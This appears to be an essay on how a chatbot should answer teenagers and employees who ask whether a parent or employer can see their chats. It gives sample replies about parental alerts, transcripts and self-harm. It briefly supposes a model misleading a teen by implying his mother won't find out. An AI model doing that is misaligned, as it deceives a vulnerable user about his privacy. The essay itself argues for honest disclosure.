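If it isn't linked to a parent's, the assistant might reply:

> "Your mum isn't set up to read this chat or get alerts about it. If your life seemed to be in danger, the company might still try to reach her or the emergency services. People at the company can also read some chats. What's going on?"

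The assistant can describe the present arrangement, but it can't guarantee that the user's mother will never hear what he says. She usually won't, but in September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. From July 2027, Adam's Law will also require companies to tell parents about some cases of serious self-harm.

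If his mother receives alerts but can't open the conversation, the answer could be:

> "She can't read our chat from her account. But if it looks like you might seriously hurt yourself, people at the company may check what you wrote and send her a short message saying what kind of worry it is, without quoting you. I don't decide whether that happens, and I may not know if it does. Would it be safe for her to find out?"

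The assistant mentions self-harm in this answer because a boy who asks such a question may be about to talk about it. It also tells him that the decision belongs to someone else, information the 16-year-old's account never received. The final question would give him false hope if the company can alert only his mother. In that case, the assistant should help him think of another adult he could tell directly.

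Some mothers can read the full transcript:

> "Yes. She can read everything here, including this question. You can still tell me, and I can help you work out how to talk to her. If you'd rather speak to someone else first, you could try a school counsellor or a helpline, and ask them what they keep private."

He gets the answer a little late, because his mother may already wonder why he asked. With a sign above the text box, he would have known before he typed anything. Pointing him to a counsellor encourages him to get help, so it shouldn't conflict with New York's ban on encouraging secrecy.

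The hardest case is an assistant that doesn't know how the account is set up:

> "I don't know. Some parents can read chats or get alerts, and I can't see whether yours can. You can check under parental controls in your settings. Until you have, it's safer to assume she might find out. If you're hurt, or think you might hurt yourself, please tell an adult near you now or contact a crisis line."

A model in this position could easily mislead the user by saying, truthfully, that it can't contact anyone. Wrongly telling him that his mother won't find out is harder to recover from than wrongly suggesting that she may, because he can't undo what he types next. If the model wrongly suggests that she may find out, he might say less tonight, but he can check his settings and come back.

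A chatbot that has no information about whether a teenager's account is linked to a parent's has to say so rather than guess. If 5% of teenagers' accounts were linked and a million teenagers asked, a chatbot that always said no would be right 950,000 times, but it would mislead the other 50,000, the only ones whose parents could get an alert. OpenAI knows which accounts are linked, so ChatGPT should always be able to give teenagers the actual answer.

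When an employee asks the company chatbot, "Will my boss see this?", an assistant that knows it is running in a company's workspace should tell him that people at the company may be able to read what he types, even if his own manager can't. It should also suggest that he ask anything personal from his own account on his own phone. He needs to hear this before he discloses something private, such as a drinking problem.
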